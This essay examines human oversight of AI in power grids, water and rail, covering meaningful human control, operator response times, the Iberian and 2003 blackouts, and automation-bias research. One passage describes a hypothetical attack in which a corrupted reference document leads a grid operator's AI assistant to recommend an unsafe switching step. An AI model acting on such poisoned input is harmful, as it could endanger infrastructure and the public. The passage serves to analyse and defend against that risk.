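# Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure: what it requires and whether it can survive competition

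## What does AI do in critical infrastructure today?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm health, safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and telecoms. Governments differ on which sectors count. The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities covers eleven, including banking, public administration and food production as well as energy and drinking water (Sharma and Pursiainen, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, 2026). The physical sectors all use operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and move equipment, as opposed to office IT. A mistake in OT can open a valve or black out a district.

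Operators usually run critical infrastructure from a control room, and much of the equipment runs automatically between their commands. AI is now entering these systems at several points. Utilities want it for better forecasts, earlier warning of breakdowns and faster engineering studies, and some suppliers also want it to run equipment. How hard it is for people to stay in control depends a good deal on how the AI is used. The term "AI in the power grid" covers very different programs, such as one that predicts tomorrow's demand and one that opens a circuit breaker.

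### From the sensor to the head office

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model, which describes an industrial control system as a stack of levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries, lists AI uses at each level, some established and some only potential.

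In a water pumping station, Level 0 holds the field devices, such as the gauge in the tank and the motor on the pump. Engineers can train models on data from these devices, but AI has almost no other role at this level. Level 1 holds the local controllers, typically programmable logic controllers, which are small rugged computers that start the pump when the water in the tank falls below a set mark. Some recent controllers also run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep the equipment in a known safe state. Level 2 is local supervision, the screens and software through which an operator watches the process and sends commands (a common form is SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition). Models here monitor for early signs of faults and alert the operator. At Level 3, which covers the whole site, models analyze the stored history of many machines, predict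 when each will need maintenance and sometimes recommend a course of action. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network, where language models and AI agents help with paperwork and planning, often using data that the firm has copied out of the OT network.

As of 2025, then, predictive models mostly sit at Levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at 4 and 5, though this is already changing, as the control-room assistants below show. These levels describe only where the software sits. A large model at Level 3 that displays its advice on a screen has less direct power over the pumps than a tiny one inside a Level 1 controller.

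### Old automation and new

Machines in critical infrastructure have acted without human approval for decades. A protective relay measures the current in a power line and trips the breaker when the current exceeds a limit an engineer has set. Nobody approves the trip, because the fault has to be cleared in a fraction of a second. Voltage regulators and the simple logic inside pump controllers also follow preset rules without waiting for approval. These are all examples of conventional automation, in which a person writes the rules and others can read them to work out what a device will do for a given input.

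Machine learning differs in that an algorithm derives the rule from past data, rather than a person writing it. The rule's accuracy depends on current conditions resembling that data. If a plant changes its process, or the grid gains a few thousand batteries, a model can become less accurate even though no component has failed. Large language models generate text in response to a prompt. Engineers usually build some randomness into them, so they may answer the same question differently each time, which is a drawback in a control room. AI agents are programs built on these models that plan and take a series of actions by themselves.

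The joint guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents because they raise harder safety and security questions than logic-based automation does. Infrastructure operators accepted long ago that machines should take some actions, so the subject is more than a choice between people and machines. The new proposal is to give actions to software whose behaviour engineers can test but cannot work out from a written rule.

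### Advice and action

The most important distinction for control is between advisory and active AI. Advisory AI forecasts or recommends, while a person or conventional software acts. Active AI changes equipment or settings without a person approving each change.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, uses AI in an advisory role. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools already in use. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible consumers will draw. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Seven machine-learning models each produce a forecast, the tool averages them, and a separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather.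 Staff read the results in a web application, and a forecast has no physical effect until someone acts on it.

The line between advising and acting is not always clear. If a model's demand forecast went straight into a conventional program that decides which power stations run, the model would still be advisory, but no person would see the forecast before the program used it. ERCOT's experience suggests that this path deserves attention. Its analysts found that most pricing anomalies in the real-time market came from faulty data entering the dispatch program, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT does not blame AI for the faulty data, and is building a machine-learning tool to catch such errors sooner, but a bad forecast could enter the program the same way. Judging how much harm an advisory model can do therefore requires tracing where its output goes.

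### Where the person stands

Writers on oversight usually distinguish four positions for the human, and Sharma and Pursiainen match each to infrastructure tasks.

With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this for restoring service after an outage, where a wrong switching step could do serious physical harm. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. Their example is steady-state operation, in which the person steps in if the software misreads a physical anomaly. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without routine intervention inside fixed safety limits. The standard case is balancing load on a grid within milliseconds, because no person could react in time. With a human in command, a person sets the goals, limits and escalation rules within which the system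 acts. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve this mode for disasters and large cyberattacks, when someone accountable has to choose between bad options.

In practice, an in-the-loop system waits when the operator does nothing, while an on-the-loop system carries on. An operator who is busy, tired or looking at another screen therefore blocks the action in the first design and lets it through in the second.

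Being in command differs from the other three modes because it concerns who sets the limits, not who approves a given step. A utility can set strict limits and still let the software run unattended within them. The two researchers treat the four modes as ideal types that a real system would combine or switch between. Their matching of modes to tasks is a proposal about good design, not a count of what utilities have installed.

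### What utilities have installed, and what they are still trying

The best official adoption figures are European. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which draws on Eurostat data, 34% of electricity and utilities companies in the EU used at least one AI technology in 2025, against 20% of companies overall. In 2021, the share among firms supplying electricity, gas and water was 9%, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises*. The industry groupings may not match exactly, but that can't explain so large a rise. Adoption is lower in transport and storage, at below roughly 12%. It exceeds 60% in information and communication, which includes telecoms, but that group also includes software developers, who probably raise the figure.

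These figures count any business use. Across the whole economy the most common application is text mining, so a water company that sorts customer letters with AI counts the same as one that uses AI to run its pumps. L.E.K. Consulting's survey *AI Breaks Out* covers operations more directly. It reports two advisory uses, with 62% of utilities using AI to forecast energy demand and 53% using it to monitor equipment and predict maintenance. Consultancies sell advice on adopting AI, so I'd trust the order of those numbers more than their size.

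CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, in 26 countries between late 2022 and early 2023. Drawing on this survey and a review of research and case studies, CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* identifies five uses based on maturity and interest: forecasting renewable output, checking whether the grid would survive a sudden disturbance, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congested lines. The survey predates most of the interest in language models and agents, but the list is still fairly current because several of the newest projects apply newer tools to the same jobs.

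One use of AI is managing alarms on the power grid. A disturbance can set off a great many alarms, and an operator has to find those that matter. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) demonstrated an assistant that lets operators ask about alarms and network data in plain English and get a table, a diagram and an explanation. It can run on a local machine with no internet connection. EPRI claims that the design keeps operational data apart from the language model and that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", meaning confident false answers. That is a strong claim for any language model, and a public demonstration site doesn't show how often the tool makes errors on a working shift. A recent update lets the tool suggest basic actions as well as explain the state of the grid.

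AI agents have advanced furthest in planning, which happens outside the control room. Before a new power plant or data centre connects to the grid, engineers simulate its effects. These interconnection studies have become a bottleneck. More than 2,000 gigawatts of US generation and storage were waiting to connect at the end of 2025, and the projects that started operating that year had spent a median of more than five years in the process. T&D World reports that Duke Energy, a large US utility, now uses agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for parts of this work. The agents prepare data and run the steps of the study, established software simulates the physics, and engineers direct the work and make the final decisions. AWS says data preparation now takes hours instead of about two weeks. This is the seller's own figure and covers only preparation, so it is weak evidence of how much sooner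 a project connects.

A mistake in such a study doesn't immediately trip a line, but it can reach the equipment later. EPRI is experimenting with its own planning agents, and the listed duties of its protection agent include checking how relays coordinate and updating their settings, presumably in the study files and not in the relays themselves. But a relay acts instantly on whatever setting it holds, without human approval. If an agent proposed a setting and an engineer approved it without much thought, a conventional relay would be operating on a setting chosen by AI. In this case, humans have to exercise control by reviewing the settings before they are applied in the field.

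Projects aimed at live operations are at an earlier stage. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, is working with AWS on tools to help operators through storms, wildfires and attacks. An AZoM article, which appears to come from the laboratory itself, describes tests of different scenarios in PNNL's own operations centre, a research facility. The AWS tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of the physics, partly to limit language models' errors. They are meant to support operators, who make the decisions.

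Siemens Energy leads a project that comes closer to direct control of the grid. Its software would look for ways to relieve congestion by opening and closing existing connections, then rank the options by risk, technical constraints and operator preference. Although the project's title includes the phrase "autonomous topology control", POWER describes an open-source prototype that keeps a human in the loop, with an operator reviewing its recommendations before any connection is switched. The prototype would be tested against traditional methods. The project is one of 278 research projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026, and nearly all of the awards are for first-phase work to find out whether an idea works.

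### How much active AI is there?

On power grids, at least, AI does little that anyone has documented well. *Market Insight*, from Verdantix, a research firm that follows the sector, finds that adoption is speeding up in forecasting, asset monitoring and planning but is still limited in real-time autonomous control because of security, regulation and operational risk. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, gives more mundane reasons for slow progress with machine learning in general: models are hard to interpret, much of the data is incomplete or scattered, few staff have the training, and security standards restrict the use of cloud computing.

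The joint guidance's closest example of active AI is a small model inside a Level 1 controller, which may balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. The guidance doesn't give sites, numbers or performance records for these models. Inspection robots are another partial example. Sharma and Pursiainen describe drones that inspect transmission towers and crawling robots that navigate water and wastewater systems on their own. The crawling robots act by themselves, but they mostly control their own movement and don't change the flow of water.

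Nearly all of this evidence concerns electricity, so it is a poor guide to how common active AI is in water treatment, telecoms or the cooling of large buildings. Firms may well have accepted more automation in building cooling than grid operators have, because a cooling failure in one building does not spread across a continent in seconds, as a grid failure can.

There are signs that energy companies are moving toward AI that acts without human intervention. S&P Global found in a survey that they have invested faster than other industries in autonomous, agentic systems and put more weight on uses that need little or no human intervention, even though respondents expect only 43% of the AI projects begun in the past year to pay for themselves within twelve months of launch. These investments may not have led to deployment, however, and some of the systems may do office work such as handling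 invoices. The speed of changes in electricity demand is probably a stronger pressure toward automation. Large data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, and a researcher at PNNL argues that people need automated tools and decision support to cope. Decision support can help an operator prepare for such swings or recover from them, but a person can't react within tens of milliseconds, so the immediate response will have to come from either conventional automation or active AI.

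## When is a person in control of an AI system?

A utility can seat an operator in front of a screen and describe a human on the loop in its safety documents, even if the operator can't react within tens of milliseconds. Most of the careful work on whether such an operator controls anything began with weapons. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems. The phrase soon entered United Nations talks and has since spread to cars and medicine, though the people who use it still don't agree on a definition. The core idea is that people can actually understand, direct and stop a system, and can answer for what it does. Two accounts explain this in enough detail for a utility to use, but they disagree about who has to be in control and when.

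### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the point that a person can be in the loop without being in control. Someone whose job is to push a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to change what happens. To define control, they draw on the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people and machines acting together, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

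Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those facts had differed in a way that mattered. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well but was actually looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a model trained on maintenance records might predict pump failures by learning which crew visits which site. Its record would look excellent until the utility reassigned the crews. Accuracy on past data is therefore not enough to show that a system tracks the relevant reasons and facts.

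The reasons can belong to the operator, but also to designers, legislators or anyone else in the chain whose reasons are relevant. A pump controller that stays within a pressure limit, whatever the operator orders, is tracking the reasons of the engineer who set the limit.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who is in a position to understand what it can do and who understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That responsibility can come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

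Tracing requires the same person to understand the system's abilities and limits and to accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. No one in either group satisfies tracing, even though no one intends harm. The same split could easily arise between a software vendor and a utility. The vendor might know where the model fails but disclaim liability in the contract, while the utility's engineer signs for the installation after seeing little more than the sales demonstration.

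### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask the narrower question of when a person whose job is to oversee a system is effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions for effectiveness from that purpose.

Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button offers only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. An unattractive option still counts as real, so an operator who could halt a waterworks, but only by causing an expensive mess, has causal power. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge can be incomplete as long as it is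 enough to avert the risk.

A person has self-control if they can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines self-control, and so does a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A person has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and give due weight to other people's interests. On this view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control make someone morally responsible, and adding fitting intentions makes them effective as well.

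Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree. They leave open how much is enough in a given setting, and say this is deliberate because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different things. That's reasonable for a definition, but a utility deciding whether one operator can cover the night shift alone still faces the hard question of how much is enough.

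### Where the two accounts part

Both accounts tie control to responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess whether the behaviour of the whole system of people, software and rules responds to human reasons, while Sterz and colleagues assess the person overseeing the AI. An alert, well-equipped overseer could meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions even if the model is poor and does not respond to the relevant reasons, because the overseer may catch its errors.

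The protective relay is the reverse case. It responds to the fact its engineer cared about, and its actions trace back to that engineer, but it trips too fast for anyone in the control room to stop it. Oversight of the relay is therefore ineffective if we assess the operator on shift. Sterz and colleagues allow that their definition could apply to other roles, from design to use, and the two accounts nearly agree if we assess the engineer who chooses the setting. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whom a firm names as the overseer, and for fast equipment the operator on shift is probably the wrong choice.

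The two accounts disagree more deeply about bad intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. They argue that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer with bad intentions is ineffective, however much power and knowledge that person has. If a disgruntled employee used a control system to black out a district, the first account would class this as controlled wrongdoing and the second as failed oversight. A utility has good reason to prefer the second description, because knowing who is to blame does little to help customers who have lost power.

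### Five tests for a utility

A utility can turn these two accounts into a checklist by asking whether a person has the knowledge, time, competence and authority to control the AI, and a usable way to stop it. It should ask this separately for each task it gives to an AI, and take the answers from drills and logs, because a written procedure only describes what is supposed to happen. For example, a utility might use an active AI to set pump speeds across a town's water network.

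To be in control of an AI system, an operator needs to know what the AI is doing and what state the equipment is in. A supervisor could test this by pausing a simulation and asking the operator what the AI last changed, why, and what would happen if it were stopped. Some of the operator's information has to come from outside the AI so that the operator can check the AI's output against it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in infrastructure by researchers at Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical attack in which someone corrupts a document that a grid operator's AI assistant relies on. The assistant then recommends a switching step that is unsafe but looks routine, and a tired operator accepts it. The operator is in the loop and free to refuse, but has no independent information that would give a reason to. Although the scenario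 is hypothetical, the operator's error arises from ordinary conditions such as time pressure and incomplete information.

One test of control is whether the operator has time to notice a problem, diagnose it and act before the harm is done. One definition that Liu and Xu quote includes "adequate timeframes" as part of control. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, to causal power, since an override available for only a split second is useless. Time deserves a separate test because an operator can lack it even when every other condition for control is met, and because engineers can calculate it.

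**Competence.** A competent operator could run the pumps without the AI and recognise when it is going wrong. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition because a competent person is simply someone more likely to have the knowledge and self-control they already require, so adding it would count the same thing twice. But a utility has a practical reason to include competence. It can't easily observe an operator's self-control on a night shift, but it can observe how the operator performs in a simulator. This heading also covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the design of the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to stimulating work and to the overseer's autonomy, and a long shift spent monitoring a system that is running normally provides neither.

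An operator has **authority** when they may overrule the AI without asking anyone and the firm will stand by a reasonable decision that turns out badly. Operators also need fitting intentions, which a firm can't inspect, but it can inspect what it rewards and punishes. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they expect to have no good explanation for overruling it. A rule meant to make operators accountable can therefore make them passive, and a bonus for the energy the AI saves could do the same.

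A person in control of an AI system needs a stop control that works and leaves the service in a safe state. For example, switching off software that runs pumps helps only if a conventional controller or a person then takes over. Somebody also has to know whether the pumps will hold their last speed or return to a preset one. The way to find out is to press the stop button on the real equipment at a planned time, with staff standing by.

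A good score on one test can't make up for failing another. For example, an expert with full authority but only three seconds to act has very little control. The five tests assess only people, so they could fail to detect a model that has learned to look for snow. Tracking therefore needs a separate engineering check on how the model behaves when conditions differ from its training data.

### How long does an operator have?

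Even within one utility, the time an operator has to intervene depends on the AI's action. In the water example, suppose the AI wrongly stops the pumps that fill a tank holding 4,000 cubic metres, and the town draws 500 cubic metres an hour. The operator has up to eight hours before the tank runs dry (these figures and the ones that follow are illustrative). But if a valve slams shut, the pressure surge can burst a pipe within seconds.

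On a power grid the critical quantity is often frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Frequency holds steady while generation matches demand. If a large power station drops out, the remaining generators keep feeding the load for a moment by giving up energy stored in their spinning parts, and they slow down as they do. The inertia constant measures that store. It is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the system's full rated output. The initial rate of fall is then:

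initial fall in frequency (Hz per second) = lost power × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × inertia constant × system size)

Consider a 60-gigawatt (GW) system at 50 Hz with an inertia constant of 4 seconds. Its spinning machines store 4 × 60 = 240 gigawatt-seconds of energy. It now loses 3 GW of generation:

3 × 50 ÷ (2 × 4 × 60) = 150 ÷ 480 ≈ 0.31 Hz per second

If nothing responded and frequency kept falling at that rate, it would reach 49 Hz in about 3.2 seconds. At roughly 49 Hz, continental European grids begin to cut off some customers automatically to keep power on for the rest. The formula includes a 2 because the energy of a spinning mass is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

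A quick operator might need a minute to respond: 5 seconds to notice, 40 to work out what has happened and 15 to select and confirm a command. That is almost twenty times too slow. For the fall to 49 Hz to take 60 seconds, the grid could lose only about 0.16 GW, or roughly a quarter of one percent of its size. Halving the inertia constant to 2 seconds cuts the time after the 3 GW loss to 1.6 seconds. Many grids are moving towards lower inertia because solar panels and batteries have no heavy spinning parts, although their electronics can respond very fast if engineers set them up to do so.

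Real grids usually survive losses of this kind because equipment responds without human action. Some motors draw less power as frequency falls, and other generators and batteries raise their output.

| Time available | Typical grid tasks | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Relays isolate faults; power electronics correct current and voltage | Choose and test the settings beforehand |
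| Seconds | Generators and batteries arrest a fall in frequency; automatic schemes cut off customers | Choose the settings and triggers beforehand |
| Minutes | Operators call up reserves, change plants' output and switch equipment to adjust voltage | Decide and act, given good information |
| Hours | Planners schedule power stations and maintenance; crews restore a dead grid | Deliberate, consult and check a model's advice |

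The rows describe normal conditions. A task can move up the table when something goes wrong, and in Spain in 2025 one did.

### Two blackouts

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel whose chairs came from two companies that the blackout had not affected. The panel found many interacting causes, and AI was not among them. In short, voltage rose too high, which caused generators to disconnect, and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

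The slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) give the sequence. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts (MW) of generation in Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 MW in Badajoz in two steps, 0.36 seconds apart according to the trade publication Enlit. At about 12:33:17 it lost another 928 MW across five provinces. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada loss, the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic schemes cut off customers, but they are meant to correct falling frequency. They do little to reduce high voltage and may raise it further, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

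S&P Global's *Spain blackout probe to focus on reasons for overvoltage* (2025) mentions two periods of oscillation, or swings in power and frequency, in the half hour before the cascade. The Spanish and French operators damped them using an agreed procedure, which also reduced the load on the lines and so raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. At 12:32:00, a minute before the cascade, voltage on the main grid was below 420 kilovolts and there were no notable oscillations, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. An operator who looked at those readings would have seen little to worry about.

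Spain's operators also had shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains voltage but does no useful work. Operators there switch them by hand. They had disconnected some when the oscillations lowered the voltage, and at 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. ENTSO-E's panel found that they could not connect the rest in time because manual switching is too slow. Spain had treated this part of voltage control as a task for minutes, but that day operators had only seconds, so a working means of intervening failed the time test. A utility should therefore set the time test by the fastest conditions it can plausibly face, which may be much faster than normal.

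The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario had nearly the opposite problem. It cut off power to about 50 million people and was investigated by a joint US–Canadian task force. It began in Ohio, where high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped one after another. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had already failed, and nothing alerted the operators to the failure. For over an hour they believed that the grid was in reasonable shape. Other grid organisations phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators saw no such signs on their own screens before the final cascade, which took only minutes.

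FirstEnergy's operators had the time and means to act, but they did not know what was happening on the grid and had no warning that they were missing this information. The task force concluded that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron early enough could have prevented the wider collapse. It also criticised the operators' training. The disaster pushed the US Congress to make reliability standards mandatory.

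More staff in the Spanish control room would have made little difference in the last 24 seconds. In Ohio, where speed was not the problem, a working alarm system would have helped, as would a separate device to report that the alarm system had stopped. An advisory AI that sorts and explains alarms, such as the one EPRI has demonstrated, would play roughly the same role as FirstEnergy's alarm software. If it failed quietly or left out the one alarm that mattered, the operator could have an hour to act and not know that action was needed. Such a tool can do great harm even if it never operates a breaker, so it needs an independent check that it is still working.

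### Control in advance

For tasks that run in milliseconds or seconds, people have to exercise control beforehand. They decide what the equipment may do and within what limits, test it, and keep checking that the settings in the field are still the ones they chose.

The Iberian findings show fairly exactly what this work involves, because much of it had not been done. Many Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell with their output, regardless of voltage. When their output dropped, they absorbed less, just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Conventional plants had to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but the rules didn't specify how they should respond to fast changes, and plants that missed the target faced no economic consequence. Many protection settings differed from the requirements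 or from what the system needed. People could have dealt with all of this on an ordinary working day, without split-second judgment, and the panel's recommendations rely on technology that can already be deployed.

One objection is that this makes the word "control" meaningless. If a machine acts and nobody can stop it, people have only built it and hoped for the best. Somebody designs a landmine and chooses where to bury it, but nobody would say that a person controls whom it kills. Some critics of autonomous weapons therefore insist that a human operator must make a decision close to the time of each attack. By that standard, every fast automatic action on the grid would be outside human control.

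Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control does not have to be close to its effects in space or time. Their example is aircraft collision-avoidance systems, to which pilots defer by default in split-second emergencies. A pilot's responsibility includes checking beforehand, personally or through others, that the system will allow the right action in an emergency, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible. Tracking also explains why a relay differs from a landmine. The relay would not trip if the current were normal, whereas the landmine is triggered by weight, whether a soldier or a child steps on it.

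Requiring a live human decision could also make matters worse. An operator with three seconds to veto an action has a choice in name only, yet can be blamed for a failure they could not have prevented. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These perceptions don't prove who was responsible, but they fit the view that having a human operator is not enough to create control.

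The reply works well for relays but less well for machine learning, where no written rule shows what the model will do in every state the grid might reach. An engineer who approves a large learned model may therefore accept responsibility without the understanding that tracing also requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar objection to the legal scholar Roorda, who argued that existing NATO targeting procedures would keep autonomous weapons under control. They argue that requiring a commander to assess a weapon doesn't make the commander able to do so.

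One response to this objection is to place conventional limits, called an operating envelope, around the model. The engineer then has to understand the limits but can be less certain about what happens inside them. Human control extends as far as the envelope, so whether it is adequate depends on the worst thing the model could do without leaving it. Advance control is clearly adequate if the worst case is a slightly inefficient pump. But if some permitted sequence of actions could black out a region, the engineer has approved something nobody understands, and the objection still holds.

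Advance control can also weaken without anyone noticing. When an operator fails to stop a machine in time, there is usually an incident to study, but a protection setting that has drifted from its requirement may leave no trace until it is needed. The person responsible for a fast system should therefore have a continuing duty to inspect it, and the time and authority to do so.

A fault current moves too fast for people to respond, but that doesn't justify handing over slower tasks that people could keep up with. If software revises pump speeds every two seconds, it does so because somebody chose that interval. If the tank holds eight hours of water, the utility could have the software wait for an operator.

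## How well do people supervise a system that is usually right?

When a pump program waits for approval, the operator has time to check its suggestion but might not do so. If the last five thousand suggestions were sound, accepting the next one without much thought looks reasonable. Psychologists have studied people in this position since the 1940s, first radar operators and later pilots, plant operators and users of AI. Most of their findings are discouraging, though results vary considerably between settings.

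### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants, is the classic statement of the problem. Bainbridge observes that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, then leave operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators are left mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. People are poor at monitoring, and automation takes away what they need to take over.

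Bainbridge relies on the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of these in the first half hour and more than a quarter later in a two-hour watch. Bainbridge concludes that nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it. That conclusion goes further than Mackworth's figures support, since people still caught most of the double steps. But the double steps came every few minutes, while an operator may wait weeks for a serious fault.

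Someone then has to monitor the alarm too, and no one in FirstEnergy's control room was doing that in 2003. Bainbridge argues that requiring operators to log the readings does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Checking a computer's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task". A firm installs a computer because the computer can decide faster or weigh more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot redo the work in time and can judge only whether the answer looks acceptable. If the firm automated the decision because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has little basis for judging even that.

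Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A controller that speeds up a pump to make up for a slow leak keeps the pressure normal until the pump reaches its top speed. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Machine-learning models seldom do, because a model given inputs far outside its training data usually still produces an answer in the same format as any other.

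Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use, and an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm at an automated plant has to act before building that picture.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument and contains few measurements. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend on technology, concluded that the ironies persisted even though machines had become faster and more reliable. Experiments have since tested parts of the argument more directly.

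### Out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then made the program fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide once they were on their own. Their understanding depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause of the poorer understanding is the change from actively working something out to passively receiving it.

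Their result suggests leaving some of the work with the operator, but it matters which part. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, compared ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a computer. People benefited most when the computer carried out actions for them, but they recovered worse when it failed. The design that performs best in normal operation can therefore be the worst during a failure, and a utility that compares designs by average performance would miss this.

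Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found the same trade-off. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it reduced operators' awareness of the situation and worsened their performance after the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

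That boundary falls within what earlier sections called advisory AI. An alarm assistant that explains the state of the grid is on the safer side, but it crosses the boundary when it recommends a switching step, even if a person still operates the switch. EPRI's recent update, which lets its control-room assistant suggest basic actions, may therefore change the operator's job more than it appears. Eighteen experiments, mostly in simulators, are not enough to locate the boundary precisely, but they are a good reason to retest an assistant when it starts to recommend actions.

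### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, the operator follows the machine's wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They also reviewed complacency, the related problem of checking an automated task too little, which appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

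DB InfraGO, which runs Germany's rail network, is piloting software that recommends how dispatchers should resolve conflicts between trains. Zieger and Richta (2025), two DB InfraGO employees, write that the software is meant to help particularly in stressful situations with many conflicts at once. When dispatchers most need that help, they also have the least attention to spare for checking the recommendations.

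Newer work on AI qualifies the claim about experts. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did a task that matched their real work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the AI properly.

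*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public by asking both groups to identify something, showing them an AI's answer and letting them change their own. Members of the public switched from their own answer to the AI's mistaken one in 9.0% of the relevant cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets. The academy selects cadets as well as training them, so the gap does not prove that training works, but it is evidence against treating automation bias as a fixed human trait. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so its results may not apply to failures of omission such as the FirstEnergy blackout.

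Effort seems to matter as much as expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Sterz and colleagues warned about requiring a report after each override, which is extra work of the same kind. In a thesis on AI support for decisions, Zhang found that lay users relied on AI too much when decisions were difficult and after repeated use, and both conditions are normal in a control room. The effect of time pressure is less clear; *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes earlier findings as conflicting and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

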